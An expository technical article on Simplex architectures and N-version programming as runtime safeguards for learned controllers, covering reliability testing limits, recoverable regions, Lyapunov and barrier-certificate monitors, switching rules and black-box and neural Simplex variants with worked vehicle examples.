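# Simplex architectures and N-version programming as runtime safeguards for learned components

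## Why learned components need a runtime safeguard, and the two designs

Simplex architectures and N-version programming are two ways to keep a computer system safe when part of its software is wrong. In a Simplex architecture, a monitor watches the running system and switches control from a complicated controller to a simple, verified one before recovery becomes impossible. In N-version programming, several separately built programs do the same task and a voter compares their outputs. Engineers devised both for ordinary software, N-version programming in the 1970s and Simplex in the 1990s. Engineers now also use both to safeguard learned components, meaning controllers, detectors and classifiers whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than hand-written rules.

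A neural network that brakes a car receives a camera image and outputs a brake command many times a second. The rule that turns pixels into brake force comes from a training procedure rather than a programmer. The procedure adjusted the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the outputs matched the desired ones on a large set of recorded driving. Such a network can brake correctly on nearly everything its developers try, but it is much harder to show that it will keep doing so on the road.

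The network is hard to verify partly because nobody can completely specify what it should do. Verifying a program means checking it against a specification, and "stop before hitting a pedestrian" is about people and distances, whereas the network's input is a grid of pixels. Nobody can write down which grids contain a pedestrian, which is why the car needs a learned detector. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, make the same observation about perception in general: safety requirements concern objects, their spatial relations and their movement over time, not pixels or a network's internal features.

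Another problem is rare inputs, such as a person carrying a mattress across a wet road into low sun. An engineer can overload a steel beam in a laboratory and infer how it will behave under normal load. Software can't be tested this way, because its failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress. Operating conditions can also differ from those in training. A network trained on dry Californian streets may later be used in a Norwegian winter, and a good score on the old images is weak evidence of how it will perform on the new ones.

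### How much testing would be enough

Reliability engineers use "fault", "failure" and "demand" in narrow senses. A *fault* is a defect in the system, such as a cracked solder joint, a wrong line of code or, in the braking network, weights that give the wrong command for some class of images. A *failure* occurs when the system does the wrong thing in operation. A fault can exist for years before an input causes it to produce a failure. A *demand* is an occasion on which the system has to act, which for an emergency brake means each time an obstacle appears in the car's path. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails on a randomly drawn demand. This measure suits equipment that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as the emergency shutdown system of a reactor. For a controller that acts all the time, engineers count failures per hour.

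Suppose the network fails on a random demand with probability p. The chance that it gets through n independent demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 99% confidence that the failure probability is no worse than p, a tester needs n large enough that a network exactly that bad would pass only one time in a hundred:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.01, which for small p gives n ≈ ln(100)/p ≈ 4.6/p.

A claim of one failure in 10,000 demands therefore takes about 46,000 failure-free tests, which a serious test programme can manage. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, supporting that claim takes 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years. A thousand test vehicles running day and night would need 525 years,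 and a single failure in that time would invalidate the claim.

The classic statements of this limit are two papers from 1993, both about ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for one failure in a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. The expected wait is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, with one copy on test, and 114,000 years with ten copies, which is about the most that budgets usually allow.

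Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure should put the chance of a further t hours without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. So anyone who wants even odds of a billion more hours without failure must first observe a billion hours without failure. Less testing is enough only if the observer starts with a strong belief in the program. Someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, and will test for only a thousand, must more or less have believed in the million beforehand.

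Littlewood and Strigini considered 10⁻⁹ a reasonable requirement. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years, and this system is one of many on each aircraft.

Debugging does not solve the problem either. It tends to remove the faults that cause frequent errors first, leaving the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. Butler and Finelli took the debugging records of six programs, assumed that each program would keep improving at its observed rate, and calculated that finding the last bug that kept it from the 10⁻⁹ target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only a long failure-free run afterwards restores confidence. This is worse for a learned component, because retraining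 can change all the weights at once, and it is unclear how many of the old test hours still count.

Ten thousand computers, each running a simulation ten times faster than real time, would get through 4.6 billion hours in a little over five years. The resulting claim would hold for simulated demands. It would carry over to the road only if the simulator produced the mattress, the wet asphalt and the low sun about as often as they occur there, and developers do not know those frequencies. The tester also has to decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than computing it.

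### How far proof has come

The alternative to testing is proof. A neural-network verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a property of the outputs, and tries to show that the property holds for every input in the set. When this works, it covers infinitely many inputs, which no test campaign can do. As of October 2026, Zheng and colleagues still describe severe problems of scale and specification when engineers apply formal verification directly to large foundation models (general-purpose networks such as vision-language models) and to open-ended neural components. They prefer to apply proofs to smaller parts and the interfaces between them, and to put a Simplex layer around the learned controller at run time. A proof about a network also helps only if someone can connect the proven property to what the whole vehicle has to do. Littlewood and Strigini had raised a related worry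 about ordinary programs, which is that a proof is about a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may not match the world.

The developer of the braking network has a component that is probably good but cannot show that it is good enough. Runtime assurance is a family of designs that allow for this by monitoring the system in operation and overriding the unverified part when necessary. Simplex is one of these designs. N-version programming grew out of the older idea of redundancy.

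### Why copies are not enough

*Redundancy* means giving a system more parts than it needs so that it survives the loss of one. It works very well against physical breakdown. If three computers have separate chassis, separate power supplies, electrical isolation and adequate shielding, it is reasonable to assume that they break down independently. If each has a 10⁻⁴ probability of breaking down in a given hour, the probability that at least two break down in the same hour is about 3 × (10⁻⁴)², or 3 × 10⁻⁸. A majority vote keeps the system running in all other cases.

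If all three computers run the same braking network with identical weights and receive the same image of the person with the mattress, they all compute the same wrong command and vote unanimously to drive on. The failure probability is still p, the same as with one copy. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) states the general rule that replication gives no defence against errors of design or implementation. Building the function in hardware would not help, since a complicated circuit can contain design faults too.

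Diversity, meaning redundancy among parts that differ in design, might help. Sha and colleagues distinguish two degrees of it. Under functional redundancy, the parts work differently inside but must produce the same output for the same input, as when two programs solve one set of equations by different methods. Under analytic redundancy, the outputs may also differ, as long as each meets the requirements. Their example is the oxygen mask in an airliner, which works less well than a pressurised cabin but keeps the passengers alive. N-version programming usually depends on functional redundancy, because a voter needs outputs it can compare, while Simplex uses analytic redundancy.

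### The two designs

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis set out N-version programming in 1978, building on a suggestion Elmendorf made in 1972. Several teams independently write programs from one specification. All the programs run on the same input, and a voter compares their outputs and passes on the majority output. If separate teams make different mistakes, the correct versions should outvote the faulty one on any given input. Railway interlockings, Airbus flight controls and reactor protection systems have used diverse software. In the car, three networks with different structures and training data might process each image, and the car would brake whenever at least two of them output a brake command.

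Simplex was developed because factories were afraid to upgrade their software. Sha and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, noticed that voting among copies made this problem worse. Upgrading a minority of the copies changes nothing, however good the upgrade is, while upgrading the majority brings the system down if the upgrade contains a bug. They instead let the new controller run while a trusted one stood by to take over. To demonstrate this, they had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited members of the audience to put bugs into the control software while it ran. They reported that control could get better but not worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a vapour-deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing, and Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using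 Simplicity to Control Complexity" generalised it. In the car, the network is the learned controller, the fallback controller applies the brakes fully, and the monitor hands over while full braking can still stop the car in time. The design does not depend on what goes on inside the network. Hobbs and colleagues count that as a main attraction, since engineers need not repeat the safety verification each time the learned controller changes. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the learned controller, even with the safeguard in place.

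The *recovery block* is related to both designs. The system runs one version, applies an acceptance test to its output, and tries the next version if the test fails. If no version passes, the system reports an error. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify runs first. A small verified routine lets it rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, and then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, a slow but verified bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct whatever the fast program does.

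A sorted list is much easier to check than to produce, but control commands are often hard to check. No simple test can tell from a camera image whether a brake command was the right one, and a test that could would be about as complicated as the network. Sha instead checks whether the command leads to a state from which the simple controller can still recover. If it does, the command is safe to carry out, even if its quality is unknown. A Simplex monitor therefore needs the car's position, its speed and its distance from the obstacle, but it doesn't have to evaluate how well the network drives.

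This means that the simple parts, rather than the complex software, must be proven reliable. The fallback has to work and run on time, and faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt it or the monitor. According to Foo's slides summarising the 2001 article, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha held that reliability depends less on the degree of diversity than on having a simple and reliable core for the critical functions.

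N-version programming has no such core. It relies on its versions not failing together, so any one version may be wrong and none has to be simple enough to verify. But the reliability of the whole system is hard to quantify. Butler and Finelli pointed out that a voted system fails at least as often as any two of its versions fail together. A target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour therefore requires every pair to fail together less often than that, and testing for this would take the same half a million years. Multiplying the versions' separate failure probabilities would avoid this testing, but it is valid only under failure independence, the assumption that one version's failure on an input does not make another's more likely. The results of experiments with separately written programs contradict this assumption.

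## How a Simplex monitor decides when to switch

Simplex does not depend on failure independence, but its monitor has to work out, many times a second, whether the fallback could still recover.

A digital controller works in cycles, which in the car might last 0.1 s each. A Simplex cycle has four steps:

1. Sensors and estimation software produce a state estimate, which for the car is its speed and its distance from the obstacle.
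2. The learned controller proposes a command, such as "accelerate at 1 m/s²".
3. The monitor uses a model of the car to predict the state at the end of the cycle if the car carries out that command. It then checks whether the fallback could still keep the car safe from there.
4. If it could, the proposed command goes to the engine and brakes. Otherwise the fallback's command goes there instead.

The monitor predicts only one cycle ahead. It checks that prediction against a set of states that accounts for everything later.

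### The recoverable region

A Simplex monitor has to check whether the system is in the *recoverable region*, R, which is the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe from then on. Checking only that the current state is safe is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. R depends on both the fallback controller and the vehicle. For example, a car with better brakes has a larger R.

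The definition implies that every state in R is itself safe. It also implies that if the fallback acts for one cycle from a state in R, the next state is in R too, because the fallback only has to continue along a path that stays safe.

To prove safety, suppose the system is in R at the start of a cycle. Either the monitor passes the learned controller's command, having checked that the next state is in R, or the fallback acts, and the next state is in R by the second fact. A system that starts in R is therefore in R at the start of every later cycle, and every state in R is safe. The monitor must also switch if the command could lead to an unsafe state partway through the cycle. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) build both requirements into their switching condition in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*.

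The argument holds for any learned controller, provided that the system starts in R, the model predicts the next state correctly, the fallback performs as modelled, and the monitor runs every cycle.

Engineers can rarely calculate R exactly. They usually use a smaller set inside R that the system provably never leaves under the fallback, and the same proof works for that set. Using a smaller set causes more *unneeded switches*, which are handovers to the fallback when the learned controller would have stayed safe.

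### Stopping the car in time

Suppose the car approaches a stopped obstacle at 20 m/s. The fallback brakes at 6 m/s², the monitor checks every 0.1 s, and the learned controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 6) metres, which is 33.3 m at 20 m/s.

A monitor that waited until the obstacle was 33.3 m away could switch too late. If it lets one more command through and that command is full acceleration, the car travels 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.0 m during the cycle and finishes it at 20.3 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 20.3²/12 = 34.3 m, which is 1 m more than from 20 m/s. The monitor must therefore switch when the obstacle is about 36.4 m away.

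In general, with a cycle of τ seconds, a maximum acceleration a and fallback braking b, the switching distance is

d = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b).

A slower check is expensive. With τ = 0.5 s the distance rises to 48.9 m.

The monitor can be less cautious if it uses the command the network has proposed. If the network proposes to coast, the car needs only 2.0 + 33.3 = 35.3 m to stop, so the monitor can let it continue at 36 m. This avoids some unnecessary switches, but it relies on the car carrying out that command for the whole cycle, whereas the worst-case rule holds for any command the network can send.

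Suppose the road is wet and the tyres allow only 4 m/s². Stopping takes 20²/8 = 50 m. The monitor still switches at 36.4 m, as designed, and the car hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s. The guarantee doesn't hold because one of its assumptions was false. Overestimating the distance to the obstacle would also invalidate it. The engineer could assume 4 m/s² in all weather, but then the monitor would switch at 53.5 m on dry roads too, 17 m earlier than necessary.

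### Three ways to compute the region

The region is easy to work out for the car because there is a formula for braking distance. It is harder for an aircraft or a power network, which has more state variables that affect one another. Hobbs and colleagues call a design *explicit* if engineers work out the region beforehand and *implicit* if the monitor simulates the fallback while the system runs.

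**Lyapunov ellipsoids.** A Lyapunov function V measures how far the system is from a target state, and it shrinks whenever the fallback is in control. The energy of a pendulum with friction behaves like this. If the system under the fallback follows a linear law, ẋ = Ax, the usual choice is

V(x) = xᵀPx,

where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive everywhere except at the target. V falls along every path if AᵀP + PA is negative definite. The states with V(x) ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, and the system cannot leave it under the fallback, since V would have to rise.

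The ellipsoid also has to fit within the system's safety and actuator limits. The largest value of cᵀx in the ellipsoid is √(cᵀP⁻¹c), so every state in it satisfies a safety limit cᵀx ≤ b if √(cᵀP⁻¹c) ≤ b. If the fallback's command is u = −Kx and the actuator can deliver at most u_max, the ellipsoid must satisfy √(KP⁻¹Kᵀ) ≤ u_max.

Hobbs and colleagues work through an example of a mass with position x₁ and velocity x₂, both of which must stay between −1 and 1. The fallback applies the force u = −x₁ − x₂, and the Lyapunov function is V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂². Under this control, V̇ = −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², so V never increases. The region V ≤ 1 is an ellipse in which the position stays within ±0.92 and the velocity within ±0.96. It therefore fits inside the permitted square, but covers only 69% of it. The fallback would also recover from some of the permitted states outside the ellipse.

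Actuator limits shrink the ellipse further. The formula for u gives a push of up to 1.27 inside it. If the actuator can deliver only 1, the proof fails wherever the formula gives more than 1. The simple remedy is to shrink the ellipse to V ≤ 0.62, which covers 43% of the square.

A recovery deadline costs space too. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems with Simplex Architecture*, design fallbacks that must return the system to a preferred operating region within a set time without leaving the larger safe region. If the fallback has k samples to do this, V must shrink at each sample by at least the fraction

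α = 1 − (r_in/r_out)^(2/k),

where r_in is the distance from the target to the nearest edge of the preferred region and r_out the distance to the farthest edge of the safe region. With r_in half of r_out and ten samples, V has to fall by 13% per sample. An optimiser then looks for the fallback with the largest ellipsoid that meets this rate.

For a simulated inverted pendulum, a deadline of 2.5 s allowed fallbacks with eight sampling periods, from 20 to 240 ms. A deadline of 2 s left three of these, and with 1 s the ellipsoids were too small to use. The optimiser took about 0.43 s on an ordinary desktop processor. These results come from models linearised around one operating point, and the constraints limit the state but not the actuator. The derivation of α also drops a constant that matters when the ellipsoid is long and thin, so a design could satisfy the formula and still miss its deadline,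 although all the trajectories that Adhikary and Dey plotted recovered in time.

**Reachability analysis.** This approach follows the system's motion under the fallback and looks at where it goes. Write φ(t; x) for the state the fallback reaches after t seconds from x. Then

R = {x : φ(t; x) is safe for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, and φ(T; x) is in C},

where C is a small set in which the fallback can keep the system indefinitely. For a car, C could be standing still in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, so its C might be a circular holding pattern, and a spacecraft's might be a set of safe orbits.

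Engineers can compute such a region beforehand by solving the Hamilton–Jacobi equation on a grid of states. The result can be close to exact, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points for each variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion.

An implicit monitor avoids the grid by simulating the fallback only from the current cycle's predicted state. This works for much larger models, and changing the model only means changing the simulation. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a long simulation is more sensitive to noise and model error, and that checking only sampled points can miss a brief violation between them. A larger C allows a shorter simulation, so engineers can do some of the computation beforehand and leave the rest to the monitor. When the model has known uncertainty, the monitor must follow a tube of possible paths,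 which takes more computation. A simulating monitor can use a fallback that nobody has proven safe, provided it keeps the last recovery path that passed the check.

**Barrier certificates.** A barrier certificate is a function h that is negative in every unsafe state and that the fallback never lets fall below zero. Formally, under the fallback's command u_b,

∇h(x)ᵀf(x, u_b) + σ(h(x)) ≥ 0,

where f gives the system's motion and σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. The first term is the rate at which h changes. At the boundary, where h = 0, it must be zero or positive, so the state cannot cross. A Lyapunov ellipsoid gives one such function, h = 1 − V, but a barrier can have other shapes and so cover more of the recoverable region.

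For the car on a dry road, a suitable h is d − v²/12, the distance left over after full braking. While the fallback brakes at 6 m/s², h stays constant because the distance d and the braking distance v²/12 fall at the same rate. When the car accelerates at 3 m/s², h falls at a rate of 1.5v, which is 30 m/s at a speed of 20 m/s. One cycle of 0.1 s therefore reduces h by 3 m, the margin calculated earlier.

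Bb-Simplex, the design of Damare and colleagues (their 2022 paper calls it BC-Simplex), automates this calculation. From the current state and the proposed command, the monitor predicts h at the end of the next cycle of length η with a Taylor polynomial,

ĥ = h + ḣη + ½ḧη² + …,

and subtracts λ, an upper bound on the error from cutting the series short. It switches if ĥ − λ ≤ 0. It also switches if the state is close enough to the edge of its operating range to cross it within one cycle, because the error bound holds only inside that range.

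The monitor was tested on a simulated microgrid, a small local electricity network, where a neural network controlled the voltage from solar panels. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 V, so the upper limit was 494.4 V. To test how early the monitor would switch, a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage replaced the neural network. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched after 127.4 cycles on average, at 492.1 V. Without the monitor, the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2 cycles. Each cycle lasted 3.2 ms, so the monitor switched about 9 ms before that point. In this set-up, the voltage in the mathematical model behind the barrier differed from that in the more detailed simulator by at most 0.08%, well below the 0.46% gap between the switching voltage and the limit. The dummy controller produced only a steady drift, so the test provides less evidence about abrupt failures.

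The later paper *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* extends the design to systems that change between modes of operation and to models with a known error bound. On average, the monitor still switched only a few cycles before a violation.

Finding h is the hard part. Adhikary and Dey describe the general problem as NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. A common method, sum-of-squares optimisation, handles only polynomial models and needs far more computation as variables are added. A general degree-four polynomial has 1,001 coefficients in ten variables and 10,626 in twenty. Damare and colleagues also implemented a method that trains a small neural network as a candidate barrier. An optimisation solver then either verifies the candidate or finds a counterexample for further training.

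| Method | Coverage of the recoverable region | Computing cost | Effect of more state variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov ellipsoid | Often small, since an ellipsoid leaves out corners | One optimisation beforehand, then a short formula each cycle | P has n(n+1)/2 unknowns for n variables, so growth is modest; the simple form needs a linear model |
| Reachability on a grid | Nearly complete if the grid is fine | Very high beforehand, then a table lookup each cycle | Exponential growth restricts it to a few variables |
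| Simulating the fallback | Every state from which the fallback safely reaches C in time T | Little beforehand, then one simulation each cycle | Large models are possible, but errors build up over long simulations |
| Barrier certificate | Can exceed the ellipsoid, depending on the shape allowed | Moderate to high beforehand, then a polynomial each cycle | Sum-of-squares problems grow quickly |

### Giving control back

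The safety proof still holds if the learned controller returns as soon as its next command passes the check. Hobbs and colleagues call a design that does this *unlatched*. A *latched* design keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the system reaching a particular state or a human operator deciding to switch back. The collision-avoidance system on the F-16 fighter is latched and continues its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground ahead.

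An unlatched monitor would make the car lurch. Suppose it switches to the fallback at 20 m/s with 3.0 m to spare. After 0.1 s of full braking, the car has slowed to 19.4 m/s and still has 3.0 m to spare, but the monitor requires only 2.9 m at this speed, so it returns control to the network. If the network then accelerates for one cycle, the car has less than 0.1 m to spare and the fallback brakes hard again. The car is still safe, but its passengers have felt the brakes go on, off and on within 0.3 s. This rapid switching, called *chatter*, can also wear out actuators and interrupt other equipment.

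Chatter can destabilise a system even when both controllers are stable. Each controller has its own Lyapunov function, and a state that one controller regards as close to its target may be far away by the other's measure. If every switch multiplies the relevant V by up to μ, and V then falls by a fraction α per sample, V shrinks overall only if the system stays with each controller for k samples such that

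μ(1 − α)ᵏ < 1.

With μ = 4 and α = 0.13, each controller must stay active for about ten samples before the next switch. If the controllers switch faster, the progress between switches may not offset the jumps, and the system's oscillations can grow. In a correct Simplex design, the system still stays inside R because the monitor checks every step, but the oscillations can keep it near the boundary and ruin its performance.

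A minimum stay like this is a *dwell time*. It can apply only to the fallback, because a monitor that had to leave the learned controller in charge for ten samples could miss the last chance to recover. Adhikary and Dey require their system to wait at least two samples before changing controller again, so that it doesn't switch at every sample. They rely on the rule that selects each fallback to keep the system stable.

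*Hysteresis* uses separate thresholds for switching to the fallback and returning to the learned controller. The car might switch to the fallback when it has 3 m to spare and return only when it has 10 m. Full braking doesn't increase the spare distance, so if the obstacle is stationary, the fallback would keep braking until the car stopped about 3 m away from it. If the obstacle moved away, the learned controller could resume.

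Damare and colleagues return control when h ≥ mη|ḣ| and the state is far enough from the edge of its operating range. At its current rate of change, h should then not fall below zero for at least m more cycles. They accept this heuristic because the forward switch alone ensures safety. To guarantee m cycles without another handover, the rule would have to use the fastest rate at which h could fall. At 20 m/s, guaranteeing ten cycles would require the car to have about 32 m to spare, so the fallback would often stay in control for longer than desired.

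### Altering the command instead of switching

A full switch replaces the learned controller's command even if a small change would have been enough. A command filter looks for the smallest change that keeps the system safe. In the version Hobbs and colleagues call *active set invariance filtering*, the filter solves a small optimisation problem each cycle:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u_des‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) + γ(h(x)) ≥ 0.

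Here u_des is the learned controller's command and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. Under the constraint, h can fall quickly when it is large but cannot fall at all when h = 0. If the actuators can always deliver some command that satisfies the constraint, h is a *control barrier function*. Unlike a barrier certificate, which applies to one particular fallback, a control barrier function only requires that some safe command exists.

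In the car, with a as the commanded acceleration, ḣ = −v(1 + a/6). If γ(h) = h per second, the constraint becomes

a ≤ 6(h/v − 1).

At 20 m/s with 30 m to spare, the filter permits full acceleration of 3 m/s². With 20 m to spare it permits no acceleration, with 10 m it requires braking at 3 m/s² or harder, and only with nothing to spare does it require full braking. Passengers feel a gradual slowdown, but the filter begins to limit full acceleration 63 m from the obstacle, while the Simplex monitor doesn't intervene until 36.4 m. Making γ five times steeper delays the filter's intervention until the car has 6 m to spare, but makes it much more abrupt. A real filter also needs a margin for the time between cycles.

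Hobbs and colleagues class filters as *first-order* methods because they need derivatives. A filter needs a model of how each command changes h, and the command must directly affect h's rate of change. If the engineer chose h = d, its rate of change would be −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. Simplex designs are usually *zero-order*, since they only test a state and choose between ready-made commands.

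A filter also follows the learned controller as closely as it safely can. If the network has failed completely, the filter may hold the car at the edge of the safe region, because it still applies the safe command closest to the network's senseless one. A switch instead hands control to a controller designed for a separate goal, such as stopping. Hobbs and colleagues add that human operators more easily trust a simple recovery manoeuvre they already know.

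### What NASA Langley proved

The short proof earlier leaves out details that matter in a real system, including the delay between checks. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, modelled Simplex in PVS, theorem-proving software that checks every step of a proof. Their model is a *hybrid program*, which combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. In each cycle, if the monitor's condition M holds, the learned controller runs and the monitor checks M again within τ seconds. Otherwise, the fallback runs.

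The whole system provably always satisfies a safety property S if the engineer can establish three things involving a handover condition G, which describes the states from which the fallback can take over.

- At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
- From any safe state, however the learned controller behaves between checks, S continues to hold. If M has failed by the next check, G holds.
- From any state that satisfies G, the fallback preserves S for as long as it runs.

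The second item accounts for detection delay. M may fail just after a check, in which case the learned controller can stay in control for up to τ seconds before the monitor detects the failure. G must still hold at the end of that time.

The proof can treat the learned controller as a black box, apart from a few physical bounds. In an example from Slagel and colleagues, a vehicle starts from rest and approaches a wall. Its learned controller can choose any acceleration up to a maximum A, and the fallback brakes at A. The handover condition requires the vehicle to be no more than halfway to its stopping line and slow enough to stop in the remaining half. While working on the proof, they found that it needed an upper limit on the time between checks. That limit becomes a requirement on the vehicle's sensors and computer.

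The basic model lets the fallback run indefinitely. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a companion paper on drones, Slagel, White and colleagues add a second monitored condition, N, whose failure returns control to the learned controller. The engineer must also show that M holds whenever N has failed, so that the learned controller never regains control in a state where the monitor would immediately switch back to the fallback. A further rule is used to prove that, after M has failed, at least one run of the system restores it, which is weaker than proving that every run does.

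The paper applies the rules to a drone following another, a drone avoiding oncoming traffic, and a fixed-wing drone that must stay inside a circular airspace. In the third case, the learned controller flies the drone within an inner zone. When the drone leaves that zone, the fallback turns it towards the centre and flies it straight back. The warning ring around the inner zone must be at least τ√(Vx² + Vy²) + 2R wide, where τ is the time between checks, Vx and Vy are the maximum speeds in the two directions, and R is the largest turning radius. The first term is the distance the drone can fly before the monitor detects that it has left the inner zone, and the second is room for the turn. With maximum speeds of 10 m/s in each direction, a check every 0.5 s and a turn rate of 0.5 radians per second, the ring must be about 64 m wide, of which only 7 m is for the delay.

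A general proof, checked once in PVS, shows that the whole system is safe if these conditions hold. Engineers still have to prove the conditions for each new vehicle from its equations of motion. Those equations may be wrong, as on the wet road, and the theorem also assumes that consecutive checks are at most τ seconds apart.

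## Simplex with unproven fallbacks and adapting controllers

In the classic Simplex design, engineers prove the fallback safe and work out its recoverable region before the system runs. They can relax these requirements if the monitor does more checking at runtime. Other variants let the learned controller change while the system runs, or use a learned switching rule, and some offer only statistical guarantees.

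### Black-box Simplex

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need to verify either controller. Their monitor always stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked. The sequence must be *permanently safe*, which means that the system stays safe while it carries out the commands in order and then for as long as it repeats the last one. Each cycle has four steps:

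1. The learned controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback adds a recovery plan, producing a candidate sequence that begins with the proposed command.
3. The monitor simulates the candidate. If it is permanently safe, it replaces the stored sequence.
4. The system carries out the first command in the stored sequence, and the monitor deletes that command unless it is the only one left.

For the car at 20 m/s, a candidate might be to coast for 0.1 s, brake fully for 3.4 s and then stay stopped. If it passes the check, the car coasts and the braking plan remains stored. If the network then proposes to accelerate and no safe plan follows from that, the monitor rejects the new candidate and the car starts braking under the stored plan. The same happens if the fallback crashes, produces a bad plan or takes too long.

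The safety proof shows that a system that starts with a permanently safe command sequence always has one. After the system carries out the first command, the remaining commands are permanently safe from the new state, and the monitor replaces them only with another permanently safe sequence. This proof would also hold for a monitor that rejected every candidate. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also proved that the learned controller keeps full control if it proposes only recoverable commands, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

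In one simulation, twelve robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. Both controllers relied on a numerical optimiser that can return poor solutions. The monitor rejected ten candidates, and all the robots arrived without coming closer to each other than 1.724 units, where the required minimum was 1.7.

The other test used simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback consisted of neural networks that compress the lookup table of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Engineers had mostly analysed that system for pairs of aircraft. In a test with three aircraft using the networks alone, two aircraft came within 175 ft of each other, where anything under 500 ft counts as a near collision. Under black-box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 ft, the minimum separation was 1,602 ft. With fifteen aircraft, the networks again failed, and black-box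 Simplex kept a minimum separation of 1,500.5 ft. A plan counted as permanently safe if it ended with all the aircraft flying nearly level and moving apart. This works because once two aircraft on straight courses at constant speed start to move apart, they keep moving apart.

Several things still need trust:

- The model has to predict the motion correctly, including the largest disturbances. A stored plan doesn't react to new measurements, so small errors grow as it runs.
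- The state estimate, the checking program and the low-level control that carries out commands must work.
- The monitor must meet its deadline. If a check takes too long, the monitor can abandon it and use the stored plan, but it still has to send that plan's next command on time.
- The system needs a safe plan at the start and some safe condition in which each plan can end.

Finishing the check in time could be difficult with fifteen aircraft. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. One processor simulating all fifteen in turn would cover about 7 s of flight in the 2 s between decisions, but the aircraft take almost a minute to reach the middle of the circle, so the check would need many processors or a faster simulator. The robot problem was much easier, and a check for seven robots that allowed for disturbances took about 2 ms.

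*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews a related design called gatekeeper, which calculates how long, up to a set limit, the learned controller could continue and still hand over safely. While this time is above zero, gatekeeper passes the learned controller's command through unchanged. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several fallback policies in parallel, since one may remain safe where another fails. For lasting safety, a simulation still has to end in a set of states that the fallback never leaves, as the F-16 plans did.

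### Retraining the learned controller

In the original Simplex design, the fallback kept control until someone re-enabled the learned controller by hand. A controller that returned unchanged could make the same mistake again. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2020) retrains the learned controller, a neural network, while the fallback is in control. The network runs in *shadow mode*, proposing commands that the system doesn't carry out. A simulator calculates where each command would have led, and the training algorithm penalises any command the monitor would reject. Since the monitor still checks every command, a bad update can reduce performance but not safety.

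They tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among twelve obstacles. The fallback braked the rover to a stop, turned it to a safe heading and drove it off slowly enough that it could stop again. At full speed, the rover needed 0.41 m of clearance to remain recoverable. The network regained control only when the clearance reached 0.81 m, which ruled out another handover for at least four steps.

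The monitor switched to the fallback in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the network about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested successive versions of the network alone, from the same 1,000 starting points, and counted the runs in which it proposed a command the monitor would have rejected:

| Retraining updates | Runs with a rejected command | Runs that reached the target | Runs that timed out |
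|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 | 49 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 | 50 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 | 22 |

Another three million steps of ordinary training helped less than the 71,000 updates. Retraining concentrates on states the rover visits, including those where the network makes mistakes. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, so the fall from 100 to 8 is weak evidence about unfamiliar terrain.

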